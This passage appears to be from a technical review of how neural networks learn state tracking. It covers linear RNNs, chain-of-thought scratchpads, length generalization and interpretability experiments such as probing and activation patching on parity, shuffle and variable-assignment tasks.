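All of these experiments told the network the correct state during training or at least asked for it at the end. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and ordinary code seldom spells out the state after each line. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned the rearrangement task into Python sessions of this kind:

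```
a, b, c = 4, 7, 9
a, c = c, a
b, c = c, b
print(b)
4
```

To predict the 4, a model has to follow both swaps. Each print shows only part of the state, because printing all of it would let the model ignore the earlier lines.

Siems and colleagues trained three networks of about 280 million parameters on sessions with five variables, gradually lengthening the sessions from 8 commands to 64 and reducing the prints from one after every command to one after every eighth. They then tested the networks on sessions of 128 commands with a print after every 16th. DeltaNet with the wider range of multipliers was accurate in all five training runs, and a single component of the network did the tracking. DeltaNet with the original range failed, and so did the transformer. Starting from a pretrained transformer didn't solve the problem. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, learned swaps when prints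 were frequent but lost accuracy as prints became rarer, and it did not learn arbitrary rearrangements.

Linear networks lose their advantage over nonlinear ones when some actions are hidden. For example, a program might contain the line `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, and a reader of the code can't tell whether the swap happened. The best a model can do is keep a probability for each possible state and rule out the states that contradict a printed value.

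Ruling out states is hard for a linear update because the remaining probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a program is equally likely to be in state 2 or state 3, so the memory contains ½ for each. A hidden action then moves the program to state 1 half the time, which leaves ¼ for each of the other two states. If a print shows that the program is not in state 1, the correct probabilities are ½ and ½ again. But rescaling means dividing by a total that depends on the memory, which a linear update can't do. Both values therefore stay at ¼, and after another round they fall to ⅛. Their ratio is still right, so a later layer could rescale them. But after 30 rounds both are below one in a billion, and eventually they round to zero.

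By this argument, a nonlinear network should do better because it can rescale at every step. Siems and colleagues support this with constructed examples but report no experiment comparing linear and nonlinear networks on hidden actions. They analyze two natural ways to store the probabilities, but training might find a better one. The problem also disappears if the program prints its full state often enough, because a linear update can discard the old memory and restart from the printed values.

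## What changes when the model writes out its steps

A transformer that answers immediately sends the problem through its layers once. If it writes intermediate steps first, it runs through all its layers again for each new symbol, and every symbol it has written becomes part of the input. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* attributes the scratchpad's value for state tracking to the way it carries results from the last layers back to the first. A six-layer network that writes 100 one-symbol states can perform about 600 layers of computation in sequence.

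In principle, writing out the steps lifts the limit on tracking five shuffled cups. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input.

For parity, Anil and colleagues used scratchpads of the following kind, shown here for an 8-bit string:

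```
input        0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1
scratchpad   0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1
answer       1
```

Each entry is the parity of the bits so far. To write the fifth entry, the network needs only the fifth bit (1) and the fourth entry (0), which together give 1. It has only four combinations of bit and previous entry to learn, but it also has to find the fifth bit in the input.

For programs, the scratchpad copies each line and adds a comment with the value just assigned. A short program in this style looks like this:

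```
a = True
# a is True
b = not a
# b is False
a = a and b
# a is False
c = not a
# c is True
```

The last comment depends on the current value of `a`. Two earlier comments give a value for `a`, and the network has to use the later one. Writing down the state therefore replaces a long calculation with a series of short ones, each starting with a search.

### Fine-tuning on written steps

When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models on scratchpads, the models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths but failed on longer problems, much as they had when trained on answers alone.

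Unfamiliar positions might explain why the models did worse on longer strings. So might the symbol that marks the end of the output, since models trained to produce it tend to stop too early on longer problems. To test both explanations, Anil and colleagues padded the strings and scratchpads with dashes, which kept the total length constant and kept each bit at the same distance from where the network had to use it. The padding helped, but the models still did much worse on longer strings.

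The models also made more mistakes in the first few scratchpad entries when a string was longer than any in training. The fifth entry depends on the same two symbols whether the string has 15 bits or 40, so a network that had learned the intended algorithm would get it right equally often at both lengths.

Anil and colleagues concluded that distractors, the bits and written states that don't matter for the current step, caused the failure on longer strings. They trained four transformers, hiding the irrelevant bits from one, the outdated states from another, both from a third and nothing from the fourth. The transformer with both hidden generalized perfectly to longer strings. The irrelevant bits did more harm than the outdated states.

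This experiment shows where the network fails, but not fully why. With everything else hidden, the network doesn't have to find the right bit and only has to perform the four-case update. Any fault that made it pick the wrong bit would disappear, whether or not the other bits were "distracting" it. The models' position scheme may have contributed, because it groups distances into bins that get wider farther back. A bit far enough back shares a bin with some of its neighbors, so the network can't identify it by distance alone.

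### A few coin flips in the prompt

Prompting with written steps worked much better than fine-tuning on parity. Anil and colleagues rewrote the task as a story about a coin, in which each named person either flips it or doesn't. They gave a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a few solved problems of three or four steps, followed by a longer one to solve. Without any change to its weights, the model followed the pattern of the solutions and was still fairly accurate on problems of 20 steps. Prompting without written steps gave poor results.

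In these solutions, each step repeats a number and a name from the question before giving the side that is up. These labels, which a bare string of bits lacks, should make it easier to find the right place. But they can't be the whole explanation, because when Anil and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same kind of coin problem, it was more accurate than the model that had only been prompted on short problems but less accurate on the longest ones.

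Combining the methods by including solved examples in every fine-tuning problem improved accuracy on coin flips at both trained and longer lengths. It made little difference on variable assignment, where the model still failed on longer programs.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning with examples can sharpen a skill the model already has. The prompted model was good at coin flips but poor at variable assignment, so it had to learn variable assignment during fine-tuning, and what it learned didn't extend to longer problems. To check this, they rewrote the coin problems in an artificial style that the prompted model handled badly. As they had predicted, fine-tuning with examples then failed on longer coin problems too.

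This is weak support, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge by leaving a rigorous test to others. Programs differ from coin flips in more than the model's initial skill, because they have several variables and the model must find the latest value of each. The artificial style may also have made each step harder to locate, which would lower accuracy both before and after fine-tuning. The explanation also doesn't cover why pretraining on text produced a skill that works on longer problems when fine-tuning on a million examples did not.

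### Steady decay and sudden collapse

Even a model that follows the right procedure will occasionally make mistakes. With an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step, about 82 percent of 20-step runs and 37 percent of 100-step runs contain no error.

If the chance of an error at each step stays the same, doubling the number of steps squares the share of flawless runs. A model that completes 82 percent of its 20-step runs without error should therefore complete about 67 percent of its 40-step runs. If it completes only 10 percent, its error rate has changed. A steady rate suggests that the model applies the same rule throughout and sometimes makes a mistake. If the rate rises suddenly around the longest lengths seen in training, that suggests the procedure worked only under training conditions, and more practice on short problems is unlikely to fix it.

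Anil and colleagues saw both patterns. The error rate of the 128-billion-parameter model stayed roughly constant from step to step after fine-tuning on coin flips with solved examples. In models fine-tuned on scratchpads without examples, the error rate rose abruptly once problems were longer than those in training.

More recently, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, found the same collapse in another model, the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They fine-tuned it on versions of both tasks in ordinary English, with integers as the values of the variables, until it got everything right at the trained lengths. They then tested it on problems ranging from the longest trained length to 100 updates. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

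| Task and method | Trained on up to 10 updates | Up to 20 | Up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, answer only | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| Parity, written steps | 12 | 38 | 64 |
| Parity, states fed back while reading | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Variables, answer only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Variables, written steps | 7 | 35 | 88 |
| Variables, states fed back while reading | 34 | 87 | 98 |

Occasional random errors can't explain the low scores for written steps. A model with a constant error rate would have to get about 7 percent of its updates wrong to average a score of 7 percent on the variable problems. It would then solve fewer than half of the ten-update problems, but the tested model solved all of them. On parity, random errors would leave the score near 50 percent. The model scored 12 percent, so it must usually have given the wrong answer systematically or given no valid answer.

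The third method in the table, which Amos and colleagues call Thinking States, removes most of the search. The model reads a few symbols at a time, writes a short note about the current state, and adds a compressed version of that note to its input for the next few symbols. This makes the transformer partly recurrent, so it doesn't have to go back through the whole problem afterwards.

### Making the next step easy to find

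If the model fails at searching, a better format should help even when it still reads the whole problem first. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) argue that each new symbol should depend on only a few earlier ones, and that this number should not grow with the problem. They prove for an idealized form of attention that length generalization follows if those earlier symbols are also close together. A parity answer without written steps depends on every bit, while each entry in a scratchpad depends on two symbols.

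In one test, transformers wrote the running parity only after every second, third or fourth bit. An entry written after every fourth bit depends on five symbols: the previous entry and four new bits. All versions were nearly perfect at the trained lengths, but those that wrote more often stayed accurate on longer inputs, even though they had up to four times as many entries to get right.

The relevant symbols are usually far apart, since a whole string separates a bit from its scratchpad entry. Golowich and colleagues gave matching symbols the same position number, so that the network can look for a number and ignore distance. For some tasks, assigning numbers to the output requires solving the problem first, so the network predicts them along with the symbols. With this scheme, transformers solved variable-assignment problems up to three times as long as those in training. Removing either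 the shared numbers or the scratchpad made them much less accurate.

Those problems are easier than they may appear, because the network only has to follow a chain of two to five references from a starting variable, and the chain doesn't get longer as the list of assignments grows. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can ignore many more irrelevant assignments than its training problems contained, but it doesn't show that a transformer can carry out more updates.

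*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes a scratchpad for parity in which each entry contains a pointer to a bit, the value of that bit and the running parity. The network can therefore compute each entry from the question and the previous entry.

A format can also avoid the search. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* describes a parity scratchpad that never refers to a particular bit. The network alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", and stops when it has written one more word than there are ones in the string. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. To know when to stop, it only has to compare two counts, which transformers do well. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained at lengths of up to 30 handled lengths of up to 60 this way, while those using an ordinary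 parity scratchpad failed. These results come from the best three of seven random starts. The successful networks solve longer problems without using the intended algorithm, which processes the bits from left to right.

The same idea applies to overwritten variables. Suppose a comment records each change to a variable, such as `b: 1 -> 0`. If `b` starts at 0, its changes must alternate, so its current value is 1 exactly when it has changed to 1 more often than to 0. A network can compare those two counts without finding the latest comment. Three pretrained language models reported final values more accurately when programs included such comments. But the baseline programs had no comments, so some of the benefit may have come from each new value appearing twice.

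*Barriers to Universal Reasoning* also proves a limit on what better formats can achieve. The proof uses C-RASP, the counting language that predicts which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs. If a C-RASP program can write out the steps for a task, then the task already belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. Tracking five cups is probably outside that class. Written steps let a transformer solve the five-cup problem at any given length, but with a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, they don't guarantee that it will learn a solution that works at longer lengths. That guarantee does hold if the number of symbols can grow with the problem, so that every position in the input has its own label.

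Huang, Wen and colleagues reach a compatible result by analyzing training. They prove that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns to solve LEGO chains with written steps. Every variable in a chain has its own name, which serves as a label. If exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with "keep" and "flip", a network trained on short chains can also solve much longer ones. If the actions shuffle several objects, it can solve chains only up to a fixed multiple of the trained length.

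The difference comes from how sharply the network learns to attend to the right clause. Using the wrong action in a parity chain always gives the wrong state. But a fifth of all shuffles of five cups move a given cup to any particular place, so a network that attends to the wrong clause in training often still gets the right answer. On long chains, the leftover attention to wrong clauses adds up. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that a network can overcome this by training on its own written solutions, which doubles the length it can solve in each round.

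*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2025) removes the search by having the model rewrite the problem at every step. The method imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that changes one cell of a tape at a time, so each step copies the last with a small edit. The paper applies it to programs that set 20 variables and then repeatedly update another one, `y`, by adding, subtracting or multiplying. At each step, the transformer does one calculation and copies the 20 values and the remaining lines into a new block. It leaves out finished lines, so the line it needs next is always at the front.

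Trained on programs of up to 50 calculations, the transformer got more than 97 percent of 80-calculation programs right. If errors were independent, this would mean fewer than one error in about 2,600 calculations. To reach this accuracy on an 80-calculation program, the model has to copy more than 3,000 lines of unfinished work, as well as the 20 values in every block. It also needs a position encoding that restricts some attention heads to the last few symbols, which suits copying. Hou and colleagues note that in some of their other tests, accuracy began to fall on inputs only slightly longer than those in training.

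These results show that fine-tuning can teach a skill that works on longer problems when the format makes the next relevant symbol easy to find, which weakens the conclusion that it cannot. But the designers solve part of the problem by choosing such a format, and most of the successes with variables avoid the hardest part of real programs, which is tracking variables whose values change. In LEGO chains no variable changes, and in Hou's programs only `y` does.

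### Taking the steps away again

Written steps can also be used during training and then removed. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first trained transformers to write every intermediate state, then removed the states one at a time, starting with the earliest, until only the answer was left. The tasks were modular addition, which includes parity, and shuffles of three objects, with 15 to 25 updates.

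Four-layer networks trained only on answers failed, but those that wrote out all their steps succeeded on both ordinary test problems and problems whose inputs had unusually high or low totals. Networks whose steps were gradually removed during training often reached over 95 percent accuracy on ordinary problems without writing any steps, but they succeeded much less often on the unusual totals. In individual runs, accuracy on unusual totals declined as the steps were removed.

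The evidence suggests that a network with all its written steps removed does not carry out the same steps internally, one per layer. Even one-layer networks sometimes succeeded without the steps, and for a fixed number of parameters, wide networks did better than deep ones, including those with as many layers as there were updates. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the networks probably switched to a parallel shortcut, which would also explain the failures on unusual totals.

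They also prove that removing steps can work for sparse parity, in which the network must discover which bits matter. Learning this from answers alone is believed to be computationally infeasible when many bits matter. A simplified one-layer transformer that uses the running parity of the relevant bits as a temporary scratchpad finds those bits efficiently and eventually answers every input correctly without the scratchpad. But this network has a built-in function that turns a count into "odd" or "even", so it doesn't have to learn that conversion, which is the part of the shortcut that usually fails.

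Removing steps in order may not be necessary. In another experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of full, shortened and missing scratchpads, with a hint about how much to write. The same network could then answer directly or write out every step, and it handled unusual inputs better when it wrote out the steps.

### Does the model use what it writes?

A correct scratchpad doesn't prove that the model used each entry to compute the next. A transformer can still read the whole string while it writes, so it could find the fifth entry by counting the ones among the first five bits, and the sixth by counting again from the start instead of updating the fifth.

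Changing a scratchpad entry can show whether the model uses the steps it writes. In the 8-bit example, the correct scratchpad is 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1. Suppose a researcher changes the fourth entry from 0 to 1 and lets the model continue. If the model computes each new entry by updating the previous one, it will write 0 0 1 0 and give the wrong answer, "even". If it counts from the input each time, it will write 1 1 0 1 and give the right answer, "odd". The wrong answer is therefore evidence that the model follows its written steps.

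*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports experiments, on tasks that include multiplication, that replaced intermediate values the models had written. The final answer often changed as expected, so the models did use many of the values they wrote, but they didn't always do so. Some errors came from shortcuts the models had learned for particular multiplications, usually those with a 0 or 1.

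Written steps might also help whatever their content, because each extra symbol gives the model another pass through its layers. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) cites earlier findings that meaningless filler symbols can sometimes replace written reasoning. To separate these effects, *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparing direct answers with answers that follow the model's own steps, correct steps supplied by the researcher, steps with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. If irrelevant text helps as much as correct steps, the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the written states.

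## Looking inside a network to see which algorithm it runs

Researchers can test whether a model uses the steps it writes by changing one and checking whether the answer changes. A network that answers immediately writes no steps, but its layers still produce intermediate results as a vector (a long list of numbers) at each position of the input. Researchers can examine these vectors with linear readouts and replace them by patching.

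### Reading activity and replacing it

A linear readout is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity while the network stays fixed. To look for the running parity after the fifth bit, a researcher records the activity vector $h$ at that position in a chosen layer for thousands of strings. The researcher then trains the readout to find weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make $w \cdot h + b$ positive when the parity is odd and negative when it is even. If the same weights and offset give the correct parity for new strings, $h$ contains the running parity in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

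A successful readout shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Some of the readout's accuracy may also be unrelated to the network, so Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, fitted a second readout to shuffled labels and subtracted its accuracy. A failed readout is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be at another position or in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

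Patching tests whether the network uses the information. Take the strings 10110 (odd) and 00110 (even), which differ only in the first bit. A researcher runs the network on 10110 and saves its activity, then runs it on 00110 but replaces the vector at one position and layer with the saved one. If the answer switches from "even" to "odd", the network relies on something in that vector that depends on the first bit. The switch is often partial, so researchers measure

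$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{00110}}{D_{10110} - D_{00110}},$$

where $D$ is how strongly the network favors "odd" over "even" in each run. An effect of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the answer to 10110.

A single successful patch doesn't identify the algorithm. The patched vector might carry the first bit, the number of ones so far or the running parity, since all three differ between the two strings. To tell algorithms apart, researchers have to work out what patching each layer should do under each algorithm, then compare those predictions with the results across all layers.

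### Four ways to track a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, made this comparison for shuffles of three and five objects. They fine-tuned language models, mainly a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, on 900,000 sequences of 100 shuffles. The models had to give the arrangement after every shuffle without writing out steps.

For patching, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first shuffle, and replaced the activity at every position from the start up to a cutoff. How far the cutoff must reach depends on how far the effect of the first shuffle has traveled. A network that takes the shortcut of merging shuffles in pairs needs about seven rounds for 100 steps. After one round, its second position holds the combined effect of the first two shuffles, and after two rounds its fourth position holds that of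 the first four. Restoring only the first position then does nothing, because later layers no longer use it.

| Candidate algorithm | What readouts should find | How much patching must restore |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffle at a time | One more state at each layer | One more position at each layer |
| Fixed number of layers | Almost no states, then all of them at once | The first position in early layers, then the whole sequence |
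| Merging in pairs | Twice as many states at each layer | Twice as many positions at each layer |
| Parity first, then merging | The parity of every state early on, and twice as many full states at each layer | As for merging, but a partial restoration in later layers leaves the parity wrong |

The parity of the number of swaps leaves half the possible arrangements, which is three of the six for three objects.

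Most of the trained models either merged steps in pairs or computed the parity first. Models that differed only in the order of their training examples could learn different methods. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model simulated the steps one by one, which a 12-layer network could do for only about a dozen of the 100 steps. They also found no model that used a purely fixed-depth solution, although one exists for three objects.

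In the parity-first models trained on three objects, readouts at around the second layer gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if only the parity were available. Patching these models in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted. Their early layers also contained attention heads that gave more weight to odd shuffles, which a network needs to do to count them. In one such model, the clearest of these heads favored odd shuffles at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested, while the highest figure in a comparable merging model was 3 percent.

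Both kinds of model failed abruptly not far beyond the trained length, but the merging models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In the parity-first models, the parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the full arrangement did. These models had also learned to give the parity across all 100 positions before they could give the arrangements. The parity was a useful partial answer, but the models seem to have had trouble computing the rest reliably.

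Li and colleagues showed that early training can affect which algorithm a model learns, even when the final task is the same. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned to merge, but they learned the parity-first method when the researchers first trained them to predict only the parity. Randomly initialized models always learned to merge if they first trained on artificial documents in which some shuffles tended to occur together.

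Li and colleagues stress that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. The patterns rule out algorithms that would produce different ones, but a messier procedure could produce the same pattern as merging in pairs.

### Following a value through a program

For variable assignment, Wu and colleagues examined a network throughout its training. The network, a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters, was trained on 450,000 of their 17-line programs, which contained chains of one to four assignments. For the first 800 training steps, it got about 12 percent of answers right, having learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent as the network began to copy the digit from the first or second line. After another long plateau, accuracy rose again, eventually passing 99.9 percent. Five more training runs went through the same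 three phases.

Patching showed how the final network finds an answer. One program contained these lines among others:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
```

The network was asked for the value of `z`. Wu and colleagues also ran it on a version of the program with a different digit in place of the 8, and copied activity from that run into the original run, one position and layer at a time. In early layers, the network reported the new digit only if they replaced the activity at the 8. In the middle layers, the position where replacement had this effect moved to the `b` on the next line and then to the `q` on the line after that. By about layer 10 it had reached the queried variable, and in layer 11 a few attention heads passed the value to the end of the program, where the network gives its answer.

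One attention head contributed to both the second and third links of the chain, which suggests that the network reuses an operation rather than learning each link separately. The evidence is weaker for the longest chains, which have four links, because the patching signal disappeared after the second link.

The network also kept part of its old heuristic. If the answer was on the first line, it usually moved the digit to the end of the program in an early layer, bypassing the chain. Replacing the activity there changed the answer more than 80 percent of the time, even late in training. The equivalent rule for the second line had faded. The network therefore runs one of two algorithms, depending on where the digit is.

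The test score doesn't show this, because both methods work on programs of the trained length. Wu and colleagues revealed the difference by testing programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the second line or later, but when it was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

The network also handled chains of up to 13 links when the answer was not near the top. This is less clear evidence that it follows every link. A network with 12 layers can't follow 13 links at one per layer, and in a program with 16 assignments, a chain that long leaves only three other lines. Reporting the digit at the start of the longest chain would then also give the right answer.

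Readouts gave a different result from patching. Wu and colleagues tried to recover the values of all 26 possible variables from the activity at the end of each line. This would work for a solver that executes the program and keeps a full list of values. At the best layer, they recovered the complete state only 8.9 percent of the time and individual assigned values 31 percent of the time. The network seems to leave each value at the line that assigned it and retrieve it through the chain when needed. A readout at a single position would miss a state spread over many lines, so its failure doesn't mean that the network lacks the values.

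### Networks that track only part of the state

A network can also track part of the state exactly and the rest not at all. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, explain when this happens and predict the resulting accuracy. Their account uses groups, which are sets of reversible operations where doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Every group includes an operation that changes nothing. "Keep" and "flip" form a group, and so do the 24 shuffles of four cups. In these experiments, the state is the combined effect of all the operations so far, so there are as many states as operations.

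The 12 of the 24 shuffles that take an even number of swaps form a smaller group called $A_4$. There are three ways to split four places into two pairs: 12 with 34, 13 with 24, and 14 with 23. An even shuffle either leaves all three pairings as they are or moves each one or two steps along a cycle. The 12 states that even shuffles produce therefore fall into three classes of four, one for each position in the cycle. A shuffle leaves the class unchanged if it moves no cups or if it swaps the cups within two separate pairs.

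The dial is much easier to track than the state. Each shuffle adds 0, 1 or 2 to the dial's setting, which wraps from 2 back to 0, so the final setting depends only on how often each shuffle occurred. A network can find the setting by counting, as it can with parity. To choose among the four states in the class, it must also account for the order of the shuffles.

Suppose a network always identifies the right class but has no information about which member is correct. If the class has $f$ equally likely members, its best guess is right once in $f$ times. Allowing for errors in the class, this gives

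$$A_{\text{state}} \approx \frac{A_{\text{class}}}{f},$$

where $A_{\text{state}}$ and $A_{\text{class}}$ are the shares of states and classes that the network gets right.

Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 100 operations. On $A_4$, one network identified the right class 99.96 percent of the time from the 17th position onward, but the right state only 24.98 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the four states in the identified class would give 24.99 percent, while guessing among all 12 states would give 8.3 percent. The network assigned nearly equal probabilities to the four states in the right class. Readouts also recovered the class but not the state within it.

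The same formula fits other groups. The last column below shows the accuracy on states when the network got the class right, as a range over training runs.

| Operations | States | Classes | Predicted accuracy (%) | Observed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles of three objects | 6 | 2 | 33.3 | 33.3–33.4 |
| Even shuffles of four objects | 12 | 3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| A larger group with the same dial | 24 | 3 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
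| Shuffles of four objects | 24 | 2 | 8.3 | 8.3–8.4 |
| Shuffles of five objects | 120 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In the second and third rows, the networks track the same dial, and doubling the number of states at each setting halves their accuracy. In a control task with an eight-setting dial and nothing else to track, a network with the same design got more than 99 percent of the states right.

Zhang and Li also prove that no method that ignores order can do much better. If all operations in a finite group are equally likely, the best accuracy that such a method can reach after $t$ operations exceeds $1/f$ by at most

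$$\frac{f-1}{f}\,\sqrt{(t+3)\,/\,2^{\,t+1}},$$

where $f$ is the number of states in each class that one can tell apart without the order. For $A_4$, the advantage over one quarter is at most 0.7 percentage points after 17 shuffles and soon becomes negligible. The trained transformers behaved as if they ignored the order too. Apart from a short stretch at the start of each sequence where they tracked the state exactly, rearranging the earlier operations hardly changed their predictions.

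More training did not necessarily help. After five million updates on shuffles of four objects, one transformer tracked the exact state only through the ninth position and little more than the parity after that. By contrast, the models of Li and colleagues learned the full state across 100 shuffles. Depth is a likely reason for the difference, since four layers are too few to merge 100 operations in pairs, but the two studies also differ in model size and pretraining.

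### What recurrent networks learn on the way

For even shuffles of five cups, no such dial exists, and transformers in Zhang and Li's main experiments did no better than chance beyond the opening stretch. Zhang and Li also tested two types of recurrent network, the LSTM and the simpler GRU, which learned another kind of partial solution. At learning rates that worked, all six networks went through a stage of about one-third accuracy before they learned the full task, though one later lost that ability.

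At that stage, each network was in effect tracking two of the five cups. Those two cups can be placed in 20 ways. The other three can then be in six orders, but only three of these result from an even number of swaps, so a guess among those three is right one third of the time. The networks' wrong answers confirmed this explanation, because most of them had the two tracked cups in the right places.

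Following two cups works if a network updates its state one shuffle at a time, because each shuffle determines where a cup goes from its current place. It doesn't work if the network merges shuffles in pairs. Suppose one summary records where the first half of the sequence takes the contents of places 1 and 2, and another does the same for the second half. If the first half moves a cup from place 1 to place 3, the second summary doesn't record where that cup goes next. Tracking only a class, such as the parity, works either way, because the parities of the two halves determine the parity of the whole sequence.

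Zhang and Li surveyed standard transformers and found only the kind of partial tracking that also works with merging. They don't say this proves that transformers can't do otherwise. One transformer that fed earlier results back into its input did go through a stage like those of the recurrent networks.

To test whether the recurrent networks used this partial state, Zhang and Li copied the memory from one run, the donor, into another run partway through, then continued with the second run's remaining shuffles. If the memory holds the positions of the two cups, later predictions should follow the donor's cups as those shuffles move them.

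They then narrowed the swap to the part of the memory that differed most between the 20 pairs of places. This part had three dimensions in four networks and seven in the other two. When they swapped only this part, 90 to 99.9 percent of predictions over the next 50 positions followed the donor's cups. When they swapped everything else instead, at least 89 percent still followed the original cups. In the three-dimensional cases, the average memories for the 20 pairs of places lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each shuffle approximately rotated them.

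The inserted state continued to update correctly for dozens of steps, which is stronger evidence than a readout or a change to a single answer. This shows that a network can apply a proper step-by-step rule to an incomplete state.

### Attention and shortcuts in LEGO

Zhang and colleagues compared BERT and ALBERT, two 12-layer Google transformers, on the LEGO task. BERT has different weights in every layer, while ALBERT repeats the same layer. When both started from random weights and received feedback only on the first six of 12 variables, ALBERT was also nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth. BERT did only somewhat better than chance on the seventh.

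To find the next clause, a network must attend to other copies of the same symbol, and to apply the clause's sign, it must attend to neighboring symbols. A BERT model pretrained on ordinary text had attention heads that did both before any training on LEGO problems. To test whether these heads explain why pretrained BERT did much better on unseen parts of the chain, Zhang and colleagues trained two heads in each layer of a new network to produce the same attention patterns on random symbols. This gave the new network much of the benefit of pretraining without using any text.

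Readouts suggested that ALBERT resolved the chain at a fairly even pace from layer to layer, roughly as it would if it were repeating the same step. BERT's progress was less regular. But some models did well on chains of 20 variables, which are too long to resolve at one step per layer, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that these models had learned a more compact method.

The networks also learned a shortcut. With feedback on all 12 variables, randomly initialized models got the last one right before most of the others, probably by counting the minus signs. Zhang and colleagues then gave feedback on only the first five variables and the last. These models generalized worse to the variables in between than models with feedback on the first five alone, presumably because feedback on the last variable rewarded the shortcut.

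In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) asked whether such a shortcut also hinders later learning. They trained BERT and ALBERT on three small LEGO tasks in succession, which had the same structure but different flip operations. ALBERT learned the later tasks faster than the first. BERT benefited less, and one of its four training runs failed altogether on the later tasks.

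In smaller versions with one attention head per layer, ALBERT's attention went mostly from each clause to the previous one in the chain, and this pattern grew stronger on the second task. In BERT's later layers, every position attended to the same symbol in the first clause. Redman and colleagues then gradually combined the tasks during training. ALBERT reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on the full combination from the start, but BERT did not. They attribute BERT's result to the shortcut becoming entrenched.

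The behavior fits that explanation, but attention patterns alone can't confirm it, because an attention weight shows where a head draws information from, not whether the answer depends on that information. Redman and colleagues therefore call for causal tests of whether ALBERT runs a loop.

### Looped networks

ALBERT is an early example of a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times. Because each pass uses the same weights, one might expect it to carry out one step of an algorithm.

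Sesodia and colleagues tested this on a task much like LEGO, in which a network follows links around a cycle of 16 nodes for a given number of steps. They compared a looped network, which repeats a block of four layers eight times, with an ordinary network of 32 layers. In the looped network, the successive nodes of a four-step path could be read out a few layers apart, the last by layer 16. The ordinary network solved the task only when trained with a lower learning rate or extra feedback. With the lower rate, no node beyond the starting one could be read out until layer 26, and then all four later nodes appeared within five layers. Patching confirmed that the looped network used its intermediate nodes to reach the answer. The readouts covered only the position just before the answer, so the ordinary network may have done earlier work at other positions.

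Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that the same looped network advanced one node per pass on some paths and two on others. They then froze the network and trained a small linear layer to adjust the activity entering one additional pass. One version of this layer made the network advance one node 99.6 percent of the time, and another made it advance two nodes 98.2 percent of the time. Swapping attention patterns between one-node and two-node runs switched how far the network advanced. The same weights can therefore carry out different operations, depending on the incoming activity.

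In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer to compute the parity of strings of up to 21 bits, with one pass per bit. It was right on every 40-bit test string. On the alternating string 0101…, the activity at the answer position cycled through four clusters. The intended algorithm would produce this cycle if each pass processed one bit, because the running parity of that string repeats the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0. But the parity of an alternating string depends only on its length, so a network that counted its passes in fours would produce the same cycle.

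Kaissis and colleagues built a simple substitute for the network's final step. It finds the nearest of the four clusters and looks up the corresponding parity. The substitute was right on all the alternating strings held out for testing and on about 93 percent of ordinary 40-bit strings. The second result is far above chance, so the clusters carry information about the parity and not just the number of passes. But the network made no errors on those ordinary strings, so the four-cluster description leaves out something the network relies on.

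The mechanism that researchers find on convenient or typical inputs may therefore not be the one the network uses on unusual inputs. For example, patching on other programs would have shown no sign of the heuristic that survived on programs whose answer was on the first line. Rare inputs contribute little to an average over test problems, so researchers could easily miss a second mechanism that handles only those inputs.

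Most of these networks are also small and learned only one task. Li and colleagues started from pretrained language models, but they leave open whether such models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language. Wu, Hu and Zhang offer some evidence from Ouro, a larger model with 2.6 billion parameters that also repeats its layers. They asked it who holds a letter after a series of transfers between people. After light fine-tuning on up to four transfers, it answered none of 256 eight-transfer questions correctly. With an added linear layer to adjust its activity between passes, it answered 251 correctly. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from the adjusted runs into the unadjusted ones raised the unadjusted score from 0 to 248.

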